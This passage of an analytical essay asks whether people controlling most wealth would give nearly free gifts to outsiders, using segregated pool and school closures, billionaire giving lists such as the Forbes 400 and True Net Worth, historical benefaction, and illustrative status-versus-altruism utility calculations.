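A wish for exclusivity cannot explain the closures by itself. After desegregation, a white swimmer who had valued the pool partly because Black families could not use it would lose the superiority boost that Imas and Madarász describe, but would still prefer a shared pool to none.

A desire to stay ahead of outsiders also does little to explain the closures. Black and white residents have equal access to public swimming whether a city shares its pools or closes them. Closure keeps whites ahead only if they have private pools to use, as they did at Leavell Woods.

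Aversion to contact explains much more, because people who feel it find a shared pool unpleasant to use. It also explains why Jackson closed its pools but kept its golf courses and zoo, where people of different races could stay clothed and keep their distance. But it does not explain why Montgomery closed its whole parks department, or why voters elsewhere chose to sell every recreational facility their city owned.

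Racial ideology explains those cases better. A Mississippi law of 1956 directed every state and local official to use all lawful means to prevent integration in schools, parks and places of amusement. People who believed in segregation on principle could oppose mixing in a zoo as firmly as in a pool. That principle also ranked white people above Black people, and to its supporters, sharing a pool would have meant treating Black swimmers as equals. Status may therefore have been part of the motive, but this status depended on separation, so higher incomes for Black families, spent elsewhere, need not have threatened it in the same way.

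Fear of disorder had some basis, since whites in other cities had beaten Black men who tried to swim in white pools. But Jackson's other facilities seem to have desegregated peacefully, and the city could have posted police at the pools or closed them for one summer. The officials gave no sign of having tried either.

Electoral incentives may have mattered more. Few Black Mississippians could vote in 1963, so Thompson had little to lose at the polls by refusing them, and the state's governor praised his pledge to maintain segregation. The vote of 1,758 to 89 suggests that such a stand could be very popular among white voters. If officials were mainly following their voters, the closures are better evidence about ordinary white residents than about the people in charge. People in charge who answered to nobody would not face this pressure, but they would not face any pressure to give either.

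Officials may also have wanted to discourage further lawsuits. Judge John Minor Wisdom, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the closures had taught Black residents that "the price of protest is high", since they could lose even their segregated facilities, and Justice White agreed. The majority found this hard to accept because Jackson had desegregated its other facilities. But a threat can be worth making even if it only works some of the time. A controller might likewise cut off a gift to punish outsiders who demanded more.

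### Schools in Prince Edward County

Officials in Prince Edward County, Virginia, did the same with schools, where the harm to the excluded group was far greater. They closed every public school in 1959 to avoid desegregation and kept them shut for five years. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the county's 1,450 white children enrolled in a private, segregated school equipped with books and buses from the closed public ones, while about 1,800 Black children were locked out. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Massive Resistance in Small Town* puts the number of children without schools at about 1,700, including some poorer white children.

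Public money helped pay for the white school. Virginia offered grants of $150 per child, and the county added $100 and gave tax credits to donors. The Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that this arrangement denied Black children the equal protection of the laws. In *Palmer*, Justice Black said Jackson's case was different because he saw no sign that the city was helping to fund or run a segregated pool.

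White families with a place at the private school gave up much less than the Black children lost. Officials kept the public schools closed despite the size of that loss, which is discouraging for anyone who expects people who control a resource to share it simply because outsiders would benefit so much. But the officials were also defending a principle of separation, and they could have educated Black children without giving it up. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in its 1964 opinion that Black residents had rejected an offer of separate private schools because they preferred to keep fighting for desegregated public ones.

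### Sharing a pool or building another

Jackson's officials also seem to have been willing to pay for separate facilities. The day after he met the Black residents' committee in May 1963, Thompson said he would keep seeking money for more parks for Black residents, along with a clubhouse and library. The city had also proposed spending $100,000 on a second Black pool, more than eight times the yearly loss on the three pools with known accounts. This proposal suggests that the city did not simply want to leave Black residents with nowhere to swim.

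In Yeadon, Pennsylvania, Black families founded the Nile Swim Club after a local white club shut them out. Picturing Black History's *Members Only* recounts that the white club stayed exclusive until it closed, while the Nile is still open and gives free swimming lessons. The Nile's survival is only weak evidence of what white residents would have been willing to provide, because its founders did not need white residents to give them a pool.

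The closures therefore don't show whether whites would have fought equally hard against Black people having abundant facilities of their own, or would have welcomed it. Jackson had one swimming place for every 25,000 white residents and one for every 50,000 Black residents, so a second Black pool would only have made the ratios equal. No city in these accounts offered Black residents clearly better pools than whites had, which would have tested whether separation was enough for whites or whether they also needed to have the better pools.

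Controllers could make nearly all their gifts without sharing a space with the recipients, for example by giving them money or a distant moon. Aversion to contact, which was probably the main reason Jackson closed its pools, would then not be an obstacle. Controllers might still demand deference. Thompson said the city could not go ahead with the $100,000 pool "as long as there is the threat of racial disturbances", so even a separate gift depended on Black residents giving up their protests.

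## Rich lists, giving lists and rank won by giving

Billionaires may hold on to their money to protect their rank among the rich. In the summer of 1996, Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, told a New York Times columnist that Forbes magazine's yearly list of the 400 richest Americans was "destroying our country". According to Time's *The Fine Art of Giving* (1996), he believed that the "ole skinflints" on the list hoarded their wealth because they were afraid of slipping down it. He called the list "their Super Bowl" and wanted someone to rank the biggest givers instead.

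The online magazine Slate did so within months. Samuel and Aline Skaggs, who had made their money in groceries and drugstores, led the first Slate 60 with a gift of $100 million to a medical research institute. Bill Gates came tenth with $27 million. Slate counted only one year's gifts and left out anonymous ones, so at least 12 very large donors were missing. Turner was missing too, although he had given $200 million over the previous few years.

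In *Ted Turner's Magnificent Solution* (1996), the financial writer Andrew Tobias enthusiastically supported a list of the most generous people. He argued that people who make large fortunes are fiercely competitive, and that giving money away lowers their place in the wealth rankings Forbes publishes. He predicted that a generosity list would double giving among the very rich in a year or two.

### What a gift costs on a rich list

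Turner's complaint is about rank among peers. The skinflint is bothered by his own drop in rank rather than by what the recipient gains, and he would drop just as far if he burned the money.

Gates suffered such a fall in July 2025, when Bloomberg cut $51 billion from its estimate of his $175 billion fortune. He dropped from fifth to twelfth on its index of billionaires, just below Michael Dell. According to Fortune (2025), Bloomberg made the cut to take better account of his giving, after he had announced that he would donate almost all his wealth over the next 20 years. The prospect of a lower rank evidently did not stop him from making that announcement.

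How far a gift lowers the giver's rank depends on how close the next person's fortune is. According to Scripps News' *Elon Musk tops Forbes’ list of wealthiest Americans*, the 2026 Forbes 400 puts Elon Musk at $908 billion, Jeff Bezos at $378 billion and Larry Page at $278 billion. Musk could give away 58 percent of his fortune and still be first, and Bezos could give away about 26 percent and still be second. Five people share the last places with $4.4 billion each, and any of them who gave away $100 million, or about 2 percent, might drop off the list.

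Even those five could afford a very small gift. A tenth of one percent of $4.4 billion is $4.4 million, which is too small to change an estimate that Forbes gives to the nearest $100 million. Fear of slipping down a list may explain why a billionaire won't give away a tenth of his wealth, but it hardly explains why he won't give away a thousandth. Controllers would have more reason to fear losing rank if they had almost exactly equal fortunes and measured them precisely.

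### How much the richest Americans have given

Forbes began scoring the generosity of people on its list in 2018. At first, it gave equal weight to the amount each person had given and the share of their fortune this represented, and adjusted some scores for things like signing a pledge. It did not count money that people had only promised. Bezos, who had just pledged $2 billion for homeless families and preschools, scored 2 out of 5. He would have scored 4 if he had paid the money out at once.

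Forbes bases its current score only on the share of wealth a person has given away. It divides the person's lifetime gifts by the sum of those gifts and their present fortune, and leaves out money still in foundations. The 2026 results come from *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026), a report by Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition.

| Score | Share of wealth given | People on the 2026 list |
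|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1% | 177 |
| 2 | 1% to 4.99% | 138 |
| 3 | 5% to 9.99% | 38 |
| 4 | 10% to 19.99% | 17 |
| 5 | 20% or more | 13 |
| None | Too little information | 17 |

Together the 400 had given at least $366 billion, or 4.4 percent. Forbes estimates that 45 of them had given nothing or almost nothing. The investor George Soros had given the largest share, 74 percent, and Warren Buffett the largest amount, $72.6 billion.

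The share has fallen for several years. In 2023 it was under 6 percent, which represented more than $250 billion in gifts, according to ThinkAdvisor (2023). It was 5 percent in 2024 and 4.6 percent in 2025. Total giving rose throughout, but fortunes rose faster. Between the 2025 and 2026 lists, combined wealth grew by $1.4 trillion and lifetime giving by $47 billion, or about 3 cents for each extra dollar of wealth. The comparison is rough because 34 people were new to the list.

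The richest people on the list have mostly given the least as a share of their wealth. Early in 2026, ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* listed Forbes figures of 0.06 percent for Musk, 0.03 percent for Page and 1.85 percent for Bezos. Of the 12 richest Americans, only Buffett had given more than a tenth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. But much of this wealth is recent. If a founder's shares double in a year, his giving rate falls by almost half even if he gives as much as before.

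The figures also exclude generous people who have dropped off the list. John Arnold, a former energy trader, was one of the few billionaires with a top score in 2020. By April 2026 he had roughly $2.8 billion left, too little for the Forbes 400, so his gifts no longer raise its average.

These are lifetime rates, so comparing them with the 2 percent of income that Americans typically give each year is misleading. Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes’ Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving* cites a study by the consultancy Bridgespan for an annual figure. Ultra-wealthy American families tended to give about 1 percent of their assets a year, and would have had to give 11 percent or more to outpace the stock market and shrink their fortunes. Most of these families were getting richer faster than they gave, so giving did not reduce their wealth, but it could still lower their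 rank because their rivals were getting richer too.

### Whether the lists changed anything

Nobody seems to have tested whether the Forbes 400 reduced giving or the Slate 60 increased it. The largest gifts have grown. The Skaggs family ranked first on the Slate 60 in 1996 with $100 million. Independent Tribune's *Top 50 Donors* puts the 2025 median at $105 million on a similar list, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's ranking of the 50 biggest donors. But prices and fortunes have also risen since 1996, so the growth may have nothing to do with competition between donors.

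If publishing scores had shamed many billionaires into giving, the share should have risen after 2018. It fell instead, though the scores might still have had a small effect, because the share could have fallen further without them.

The contest for generosity may also attract different people from the contest for wealth. Only 19 members of the Forbes 400 were among the 50 biggest donors of 2025. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large stake in Amazon in her divorce from Bezos, was not among the 50, though she had given away some $26 billion since 2020. The Butler Eagle (2026) explains that she declined to say how much she was putting into the funds through which she gives. Scott had donated 46 percent of her wealth while issuing few press releases, according to Fortune (2026). Donors like her do not seem to need recognition from a magazine, though her giving has made her famous.

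Donors can also win a place on a list without helping anyone poor. Six of the top ten donors on the first Slate 60 gave to universities or colleges, and others gave to a museum, an orchestra and a research institute. Only Soros gave mainly to other causes, funding help for immigrants and projects in Russia. In 2000 the commentator Arianna Huffington proposed marking down "self-aggrandizing, pointless, and redundant gifts" and marking up gifts to schools, grassroots groups and the fight against poverty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Slate’: Ranking Charity Donors* (2000) reports that when Slate applied her formula, Bill and Melinda Gates stayed first, but James Clark, the founder of Netscape, fell from second to seventh because he had given $150 million for an engineering centre at Stanford. Outsiders would do better if controllers competed on a list like Huffington's than if controllers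 competed on total spending.

### The record of the Giving Pledge

Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge lets billionaires earn some of the credit before they give, because members can hand over the promised half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025, fifteen years after the pledge began, the Institute for Policy Studies found only one living couple who had fulfilled it, according to Fortune (2026). Members who plan to give at death haven't broken their promise, but the original American members' combined wealth has almost quadrupled, so the pledge has not yet made most of them less rich.

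Signing the pledge is also a poor guide to who gives. Soros never signed it. The banker Denny Sanford did, but was removed in 2023 after a criminal investigation in which prosecutors eventually declined to bring charges. He kept giving after losing that honour, and Fortune notes that he ranked 14th among the top donors of 2025.

The pledge's founders have since had their own falling-out. In June 2026 Fortune reported that Buffett had broken with a "lifetime" commitment to the Gates Foundation, as controversy grew over Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A month later, Fortune reported that Buffett was handing $140 billion to his family's foundations. He was still giving the money away, but that may be little comfort to someone relying on a particular donor or foundation.

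### True Net Worth

Forbes has tried to let billionaires give without losing rank. At the TED conference in April 2026, its editor-in-chief, Randall Lane, announced a measure called True Net Worth. Lane said it adds a person's donations to their ordinary net worth, and counts the donations as if the donor still owned them and they had grown in value. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* (2026) said it was unclear when the rankings would appear online. Forbes published them on 20 April, according to ETV Bharat's Hindi-language report *दान करने में पीछे दुनिया के कई अरबपति* (2026).

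| Person | Ordinary world rank | Fortune | Gifts plus assumed growth | True Net Worth | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 1 | $839 billion | $19 billion | $858 billion | 1 |
| Bill Gates | 19 | $108 billion | $356 billion | $464 billion | 2 |
| Warren Buffett | 9 | $149 billion | $214 billion | $363 billion | 3 |
| Larry Page | 2 | $257 billion | $27 billion | $284 billion | 4 |
| Sergey Brin | 3 | $237 billion | $41 billion | $278 billion | 5 |
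| MacKenzie Scott | 84 | $28.6 billion | $54.2 billion | $82.8 billion | 26 |

Gates rises from 19th to 2nd mainly because he gave early. ETV Bharat reports that he and Melinda French Gates have put about $60 billion into their foundation since 2000, so most of the $356 billion is growth that Forbes assumes the money would have earned if he had kept it. At an assumed 8 percent a year, $1 billion given 26 years ago would now count as $7.4 billion, while $1 billion given last year would count as $1.08 billion.

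True Net Worth removes the penalty that Turner complained about. Suppose again that Ada has 1,000,000, Ben has 999,500 and Ada gives Carl 900. She falls to second place on an ordinary rich list, but her True Net Worth is still 1,000,000, so she stays first by that measure.

However, Ada would also have stayed first if she had kept the 900. True Net Worth doesn't reward her for giving, because it ranks a generous person and a miser equally as long as the miser doesn't spend the money. Someone who cared only about this ranking would have no reason to prefer giving or keeping, so slight goodwill would be enough to make them give. The cheap-gift argument requires nothing more from peers. But a controller who dislikes Carl's rise would be no more willing to give than before.

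Some of the gifts that Forbes counts may not have reached anyone in need. By its stricter measure of money paid out, Page had given $0.1 billion and Musk $0.5 billion, yet True Net Worth credits them with $27 billion and $19 billion. Growth alone can't plausibly explain such large differences. They probably arise because True Net Worth counts money as soon as it enters a donor's own foundation. ETV Bharat reports that $8.5 billion of Musk's giving went to the Musk Foundation, which has kept most of it. A billionaire could therefore keep his place in the ranking, and much of his control over the money, without outsiders getting much of it. True Net Worth also doesn't account for who benefits or how much good the money does.

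The idea is older than Forbes's announcement. When Gates was worth $63.6 billion and had given $28 billion to his foundation, the journalist Felix Salmon suggested adding gifts back to fortunes, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Even without assuming any growth in the donated money, this put Gates above Carlos Slim, then the richest person in the world. The Forbes 400 published in September 2026 still ranks people by the wealth they have kept.

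### Giving as a way to gain rank

A gift may raise the donor's status as well as protect them from a penalty. In a 1998 model by the economist William Harbaugh, donors get satisfaction from their own consumption, from the act of giving (a "warm glow") and from prestige. The prestige depends on what the charity tells other people about the gift, not on the exact amount.

Charities often publish donors' names in categories, such as everyone who gave at least $1,000. A person who would have given $800 may then give $1,000 to get into the category. Another who would have given $1,200 may cut her gift to $1,000, since nobody will see the difference. Harbaugh found that gifts to a law school clustered at the bottom of each category.

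Forbes's scores could have the same effect. Someone who has given 4.9 percent of his fortune can move from a 2 to a 3 with a small extra gift, while someone who has given 20 percent already has a 5, the same score as Soros. A controller who wanted a top score on such a list would have to give much more than a tiny share of her wealth. On a list that ranked gifts in dollars, a tiny share could put her first if her rivals gave less. If they tried to outdo her, they would be in an arms race like the one Frank describes, except that outsiders would receive the money.

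The potlatch of the Pacific Northwest is the classic example of gaining rank by giving. At these ceremonies, a host fed his guests and gave away blankets, canoes and other valuables, and the guests acted as witnesses to his titles and standing. In 1960 the anthropologist Wayne Suttles described how this worked among the Coast Salish, who lived around what is now the border between Washington State and British Columbia.

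Food there was plentiful, but not everywhere at once. In Suttles's account, a family with a surplus took food to its in-laws in another village, who thanked them with lasting valuables such as blankets. A family that kept bringing food would accumulate these valuables, while one that kept receiving it would eventually run short of them. When the richer family gave its valuables away at a potlatch, it gained prestige, and other villages could keep exchanging valuables for food. The desire for status helped to spread food and wealth, whether or not the hosts cared about their guests' needs.

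Later anthropologists have disputed how much potlatches did to relieve shortages. Hosts usually gave more to guests of higher rank, not to whoever was poorest, and a guest who accepted a gift might have to match it later. In some groups, hosts destroyed valuables to shame their rivals. If prestige comes from sacrifice, burning a blanket can earn as much prestige as giving it to someone who is cold, and a gift that requires almost no sacrifice may earn none.

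Rich people in Greek and Roman cities gave in ways that reached more of the public. They paid for baths, theatres, games, banquets and cheap grain, and their cities thanked them with statues, inscriptions and seats of honour. They competed for these honours, which only the city could award, and left behind things that ordinary citizens could use, such as the library that Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator, gave his home town of Comum.

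Benefactors' generosity did little to narrow the gap between them and the rest of the city. When they handed out money in the towns of Roman Italy, town councillors often received more than ordinary citizens, and slaves usually got nothing. Anyone who read the inscription on a donated building could also see who had paid for it. Such gifts could satisfy a controller who wanted deference.

Benefactors also had practical reasons to be generous. Towns expected officeholders to spend money on the public, and a crowd could turn on a rich man who refused. In the Greek city of Prusa, a crowd angry about the price of grain threatened the house of the orator Dio Chrysostom. Some of the generosity that looks like a taste for prestige was therefore a way to avoid trouble with neighbours, and controllers with absolute power would not have that reason to give.

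### Who confers the prestige

A gift earns prestige only if someone the giver cares about admires it. Public opinion doesn't seem to have much influence on today's richest people. When Lane announced True Net Worth, he showed a rating in which only 31 percent of people viewed billionaires favourably, the same as for members of Congress. Yet the share of wealth that the Forbes 400 had given away kept falling. Billionaires may not care much about being disliked, or they may doubt that giving would make them more popular.

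Peers may matter more, and they don't always admire giving. In June 2026 Fortune quoted Musk as saying that, "sadly", Scott's giving makes the world a worse place. If most controllers thought as he did, a generous one would lose standing with them both for having less money and for having given it away. But attitudes can change. A month later, a Nobel-winning economist challenged Musk to give away his entire fortune by 2036, and Musk replied that he was "actually going to do something along these lines", according to Fortune.

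Controllers would still have their families as an audience even if they ruled everyone else. Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge says children*, reports that many heirs are pressing their parents and grandparents to give their fortunes away faster. This pressure is hard to attribute to self-interest, since it would reduce the heirs' own inheritance. But heirs who speak to a philanthropy organisation are unlikely to be typical, and others may quietly prefer to keep the money.

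Controllers would not need anyone's approval to stay rich or safe, but people often want admiration for its own sake. Alexander's controller, for example, hopes to be remembered for millions of years. Others might give without an audience, as most of the rich Dutch households did when they forwarded Joost's cash.

A controller with enough power could get praise without giving anything away. She could order statues of herself and punish anyone who laughed at them. If that satisfied her, she would have no need to be generous. But to win sincere admiration, she would have to let outsiders say what they thought of her, and they would be freer to do so if they didn't depend on her for next month's income. Vanity could then lead her to give them wealth of their own rather than an allowance.

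Controllers who compete for prestige could also come to oppose one another's gifts. If Ada wants to be the most admired giver, she loses when Ben makes Carl rich, even if she has nothing against Carl. She may hurry to give first, or she could try to stop Ben. From the reign of Augustus onwards, senators largely stopped putting up public buildings in the city of Rome, where the emperor and his family became the main benefactors. Senators continued to give in other towns, where they were less of a threat to him. A controller with enough power might likewise forbid the others to give so that she receives all the gratitude, and outsiders would then depend on the generosity of one person instead of several.

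## When status concern outweighs a nearly free gift: a calculation

A simple formula can put goodwill towards outsiders and dislike of their rise on the same scale. The one below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model or a forecast. If x is a controller's wealth and y is a typical outsider's, the controller's satisfaction is:

ln x + a ln y − s ln y

The altruism weight, a, is how much an outsider's gain raises her satisfaction through goodwill. The status weight, s, is how much the same gain lowers it through status concern. Doubling a fortune adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, ln, whether the fortune starts at 100 or at a million, so each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more.

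Suppose a gift takes one billionth of the controller's wealth and makes every outsider a million times richer. Her material loss is about 0.000000001. The outsiders' gain raises ln y by 13.8, so if s is 0.1, she loses 1.38 in status. The table compares two controllers who differ only in their goodwill.

| Altruism weight | Gain from goodwill | Status cost | Material cost | Net effect | Decision |
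|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.000000001 | −0.69 | Refuses |
| 0.15 | 2.07 | 1.38 | 0.000000001 | +0.69 | Gives |

The controller who refuses has some goodwill, but her concern for status outweighs it, so she would refuse even if the gift were completely free. She would give only if her altruism weight exceeded her status weight by about 0.00000000007. For a gift that takes a share g of her wealth and makes outsiders m times richer, the required margin is −ln(1 − g) / ln m. A gift that took 10 percent of her wealth and made outsiders ten times richer would require a margin of 0.046.

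The weights in the table are also larger than they look. To a controller, a net effect of 0.69 is worth about as much as doubling her own wealth. The generous controller would give up to half her fortune to make outsiders a million times richer, and the other would pay up to half of hers to prevent it. Few people seem to feel so strongly about strangers. If the two weights differed by only 0.001, a controller would pay at most 1.4 percent of her fortune to get her way, which is still far more than a billionth of it.

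### Other ways to measure a lead

The loss of status is large because the formula measures the gap to outsiders as a ratio. Suppose there are 8 billion outsiders, and a controller can make them all a million times richer with a billionth of her wealth. She must then start with about 8 septillion (8 × 10²⁴) times as much as each of them. The gift cuts that ratio by a factor of a million, to about 8 quintillion (8 × 10¹⁸).

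She might instead care about an outsider's wealth as a fraction of her own, which would replace s ln y with s × y/x. That fraction rises from about 10⁻²⁵ to about 10⁻¹⁹, so her loss of status is far smaller even than her material loss, and both controllers in the table would give. The two versions differ only in whether she feels a change in her lead as a multiple or as a share.

If she cares only about rank, the gift does not lower her status, because everyone stays in the same order. *Allocating Positional Goods* defines a buyer's status as the share of people on lower tiers plus half the share on the same tier. Suppose 1,000 controllers have a top-tier good and 8 billion outsiders have a lower-tier one. Each controller's status is almost 1 and each outsider's is almost 0.5. A gift of money that moves no one to a different tier changes neither figure.

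If the controllers open the top tier to everyone, all 8 billion people have the same status, 0.5. Each controller loses almost half a point, while each outsider gains less than a ten-millionth of a point, which is too small to notice. Outsiders may still benefit from the good itself.

The table applies a status weight of 0.1 to each measure.

| What the controller cares about | Status cost of the gift | Altruism weight needed to give |
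|---|---|---|
| Ratio of her wealth to an outsider's | 1.38 | Just over 0.1 |
| Outsider's wealth as a fraction of hers | About 10⁻²⁰ | About 0.00000000007 |
| Rank order | 0 | About 0.00000000007 |
| Exclusivity, if the gift leaves out the top tier | 0 | About 0.00000000007 |
| Exclusivity, if the gift opens the top tier | 0.05 | About 0.004 |

### People who dislike being ahead

The best-known economic model of such preferences assumes that nobody likes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, propose that people dislike being behind others and, usually less strongly, dislike being ahead of them. For someone who is ahead of one other person, satisfaction is:

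x − β(x − y)

Here β measures the dislike of being ahead. The formula can be rewritten as (1 − β)x + βy, so β plays a similar role to a − s. A person with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. Anyone with a positive β would welcome a gift to the other person if someone else paid for it, and anyone with a negative β would object.

To fit the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt suggest that β is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for another 30 percent and 0.6 for the remaining 40 percent. On these figures, nobody would object to a free gift. But Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never negative, while acknowledging that people who like being ahead "clearly exist". They leave such people out because including them would hardly change the predictions for the games they study. Some of the people assigned a β of 0 could therefore have a negative β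 and the model would fit just as well, so its fit does not show that people who like being ahead are rare.

More direct estimates are reassuring. Economists had 174 Swiss university students choose between pairs of payments to themselves and a stranger. When they were ahead of the stranger, about 40 percent of the students would pay an average of 86 cents to raise the stranger's income by a dollar, and about 50 percent would pay 15 cents. The other 10 percent would pay to reduce the income of someone ahead of them, but showed no significant willingness to help someone behind. No group begrudged the gains of poorer people, though the larger groups could include a few individuals who did. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, likewise conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. That alone does not show whether β is positive or negative, because people who are not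 purely self-interested may be envious.

A controller who dislikes inequality may still not give. Fehr and Schmidt's model averages a person's comparisons with everyone else in the group, so a giver who divides a dollar among N poorer people benefits only if β exceeds N/(N + 1). The threshold is one half for one recipient, two thirds for two, and almost exactly 1 for 8 billion. Someone with a β of 0.6 would give the dollar to one poorer person but would not divide it between two.

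That prediction applies the model beyond the small laboratory groups it was designed for, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that its linear treatment of money may be unrealistic. The model predicts that people dividing a sum with a stranger will give either nothing or half, but in one experiment they cite, 60 percent gave something in between. The linear treatment also means that a controller's last dollar is worth as much to her as her first, so a gift never becomes a trivial loss, however rich she is.

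### One generous controller against a veto

In the earlier example of ten controllers, a small hostile minority could block a gift that needed everyone's consent. The table extends the example to populations with different shares of willing givers and adds a majority vote.

| Share of population willing to give | Chance that at least one of ten is willing | Chance that at least six are | Chance that all ten are |
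|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |

If nine in ten people were willing to give, a majority vote would be nearly as good for outsiders as letting each controller give alone, but it would be far worse if half or fewer were willing. If all ten controllers must agree, outsiders will probably get nothing even when nine in ten people would give.

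Fehr and Schmidt find a similar effect in games where four players can each pay into a common fund. In a typical version, one player with a β below 0.5 is enough to undermine cooperation. Only 2.6 percent of random groups would consist entirely of people above that level, and in the final rounds of these experiments 73 percent of players contributed nothing. When players could pay to punish those who contributed too little, about 80 percent contributed everything. By punishing free riders, a few people who hate being worse off than them can make it too expensive for the others not to contribute.

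Controllers who opposed a gift might also punish donors. In the same model, how much a player must enjoy being ahead to do this depends on what punishment costs. In a group of four, β would have to be −3 or lower if destroying a dollar cost 50 cents, −0.75 or lower if it cost 20 cents, and −0.03 or lower if it cost one cent. Controllers who can hurt one another cheaply could therefore do so even with a fairly weak taste for being ahead.

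The other controllers could also bribe a donor to keep her money. In the ratio example, each controller with an altruism weight of 0.05 would pay up to half her own fortune to stop the gift. If all fortunes were equal, two of them could together double the donor's wealth, which is about what she would require to abandon her plan. So the right to give without others' consent protects outsiders less well if opponents of the gift care strongly and can make binding deals.

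As with the Forbes 400, a tiny gift would hardly threaten a controller's rank among peers. Suppose the fortunes of 1,000 controllers are evenly spread between 1 and 2 units. A controller with 1.5 units who gives away a billionth of her fortune will almost certainly keep her place, because the next person is about a thousandth of a unit behind. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* reports that Amodei has pledged 10 percent. If the controller alone gives away that share, she drops about 150 places.

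If she puts a weight of 0.1 on the share of peers below her, her loss from falling those 150 places is 0.015. Her material loss from a 10 percent gift is 0.105, seven times as much. The weight would have to be about 0.7 for the two losses to be equal.

### Whether controllers compare themselves with outsiders

The ratio formula assumes that a controller compares herself with people who have almost nothing relative to her. The philosopher David Hume gave reasons both for and against this in *Of malice and envy*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thought people want a larger lead over their inferiors and are hurt when it shrinks, because they compare the new lead with the old one. If he is right, the pain may fade as controllers get used to the smaller lead, and a controller who grew up among rich outsiders might never feel it.

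But Hume also argued that people mostly envy those close to them. A common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, because a "great disproportion cuts off the relation" between soldier and general. A controller trillions of times richer than outsiders might likewise not compare herself with them at all. Hume noted that people still make the comparison despite the distance when one has authority over the other. He thought the great take extra pleasure in their position when they compare it with their slaves'. A controller who governed outsiders might therefore mind their rise more than one who lived in a distant galaxy and never gave them orders.

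Outsiders' huge gain could still matter more to a controller than a neighbour's small one. *Open Thread 415* uses the example of a 20 percent difference in the size of two moons. If a neighbour's moon grows by that much and the controller gives the neighbour a status weight of 0.1, her status loss under the ratio formula is only 0.018. That is about one seventy-sixth of her loss from making outsiders a million times richer. The neighbour's gain would matter more only if she gave the neighbour more than 76 times as much status weight as outsiders.

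Distance could also weaken goodwill, so it helps outsiders only if it weakens rivalry more. If it cuts both weights to a hundredth, a controller with an altruism weight of 0.05 and a status weight of 0.1 ends up with 0.0005 and 0.001, and she still refuses.

In the theoretical model in *The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2026), people care only about those they interact with and adjust how much they care according to what makes them happier. Caring about someone reduces the satisfaction people get from their own gains, so the rich have more to lose by caring and tend to become selfish. Spite can arise only when some people's circumstances, such as their health or security, are bad enough to make their baseline happiness negative, and it is directed at the worst off.

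If controllers behaved like the rich people in that model, both of their weights might be zero. They would not object to someone else's gift to outsiders, but they would not make one themselves, because they would value even a billionth of their wealth slightly more than nothing. The model shows what follows from its assumptions rather than how rich people actually behave, and the rich Dutch households who forwarded Joost's money seem to have had at least a little goodwill.

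### When enough is enough

Concern for status may also stop growing once a lead is large enough. A controller who wants to be a thousand times richer than outsiders, and doesn't care about a larger lead, loses no status in the example, since she ends up 8 quintillion times richer. The decal experiment by Freer and colleagues is some evidence for this, because each further step ahead mattered less than the one before.

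Goodwill may reach its limit first, however. Suppose a controller has an altruism weight of 0.15 and a status weight of 0.1, but her goodwill is satisfied once outsiders are ten times richer. A gift that makes them ten times richer gains her 0.35 from goodwill and loses her 0.23 from status, so she makes it. A gift that makes them a million times richer gains her the same 0.35 but loses her 1.38, so she refuses, even though she could afford it and gives altruism more weight than status.

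### Plenty without a longer life or a vote

Controllers could also choose what to give. Suppose a treatment that slows ageing costs almost nothing to copy and is worth as much to outsiders as becoming ten times richer. A controller has an altruism weight of only 0.01. She doesn't mind outsiders having money, but she puts a weight of 0.1 on her status as one of the few people with the treatment.

| Gift | Gain from goodwill | Status cost | Net effect |
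|---|---|---|---|
| A million times more wealth | 0.138 | 0 | +0.138 |
| The treatment | 0.023 | 0.05 | −0.027 |
| Both | 0.161 | 0.05 | +0.111 |

If she had to give both the money and the treatment or neither, she would give both. If she can choose, she gives the money and keeps the treatment to herself. She would share the treatment separately only if her altruism weight were above about 0.022. Outsiders would therefore do better if an agreement tied the two together.

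The status cost here is calculated from the number of people who have the treatment, not from the superiority-seeking formula. Withholding the treatment could be difficult once outsiders were rich enough to develop their own version, which controllers might then have to ban.

Enhancement, such as a treatment that makes people more intelligent, could threaten a controller who cares only about rank. Her fortune may be quintillions of times larger than an outsider's, but her lead in capability is probably far smaller. If she is three times as capable as outsiders and the treatment makes them five times as capable as before, they overtake her. She could keep her rank if she also enhanced herself enough.

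Political standing is different because a controller loses a lot by sharing it, even if she does not care about status. If 1,000 controllers each hold a thousandth of all political power and then give 8 billion outsiders equal votes, each controller's share falls by a factor of about 8 million. If a controller values power as the formula values wealth, with satisfaction rising by 0.69 for each doubling, her satisfaction falls by 15.9. Economic growth would not reduce this loss, because it does not create more political power to share.

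In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander, who makes the argument for cheap gifts, calls rule by a tiny number of people a serious concern, but says it is more about things like democracy and freedom than about readers being poor. The critique *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* also says that abundance would not make a permanent underclass tolerable. Outsiders who received a fortune but no political power would depend on the controllers to let them keep the fortune.
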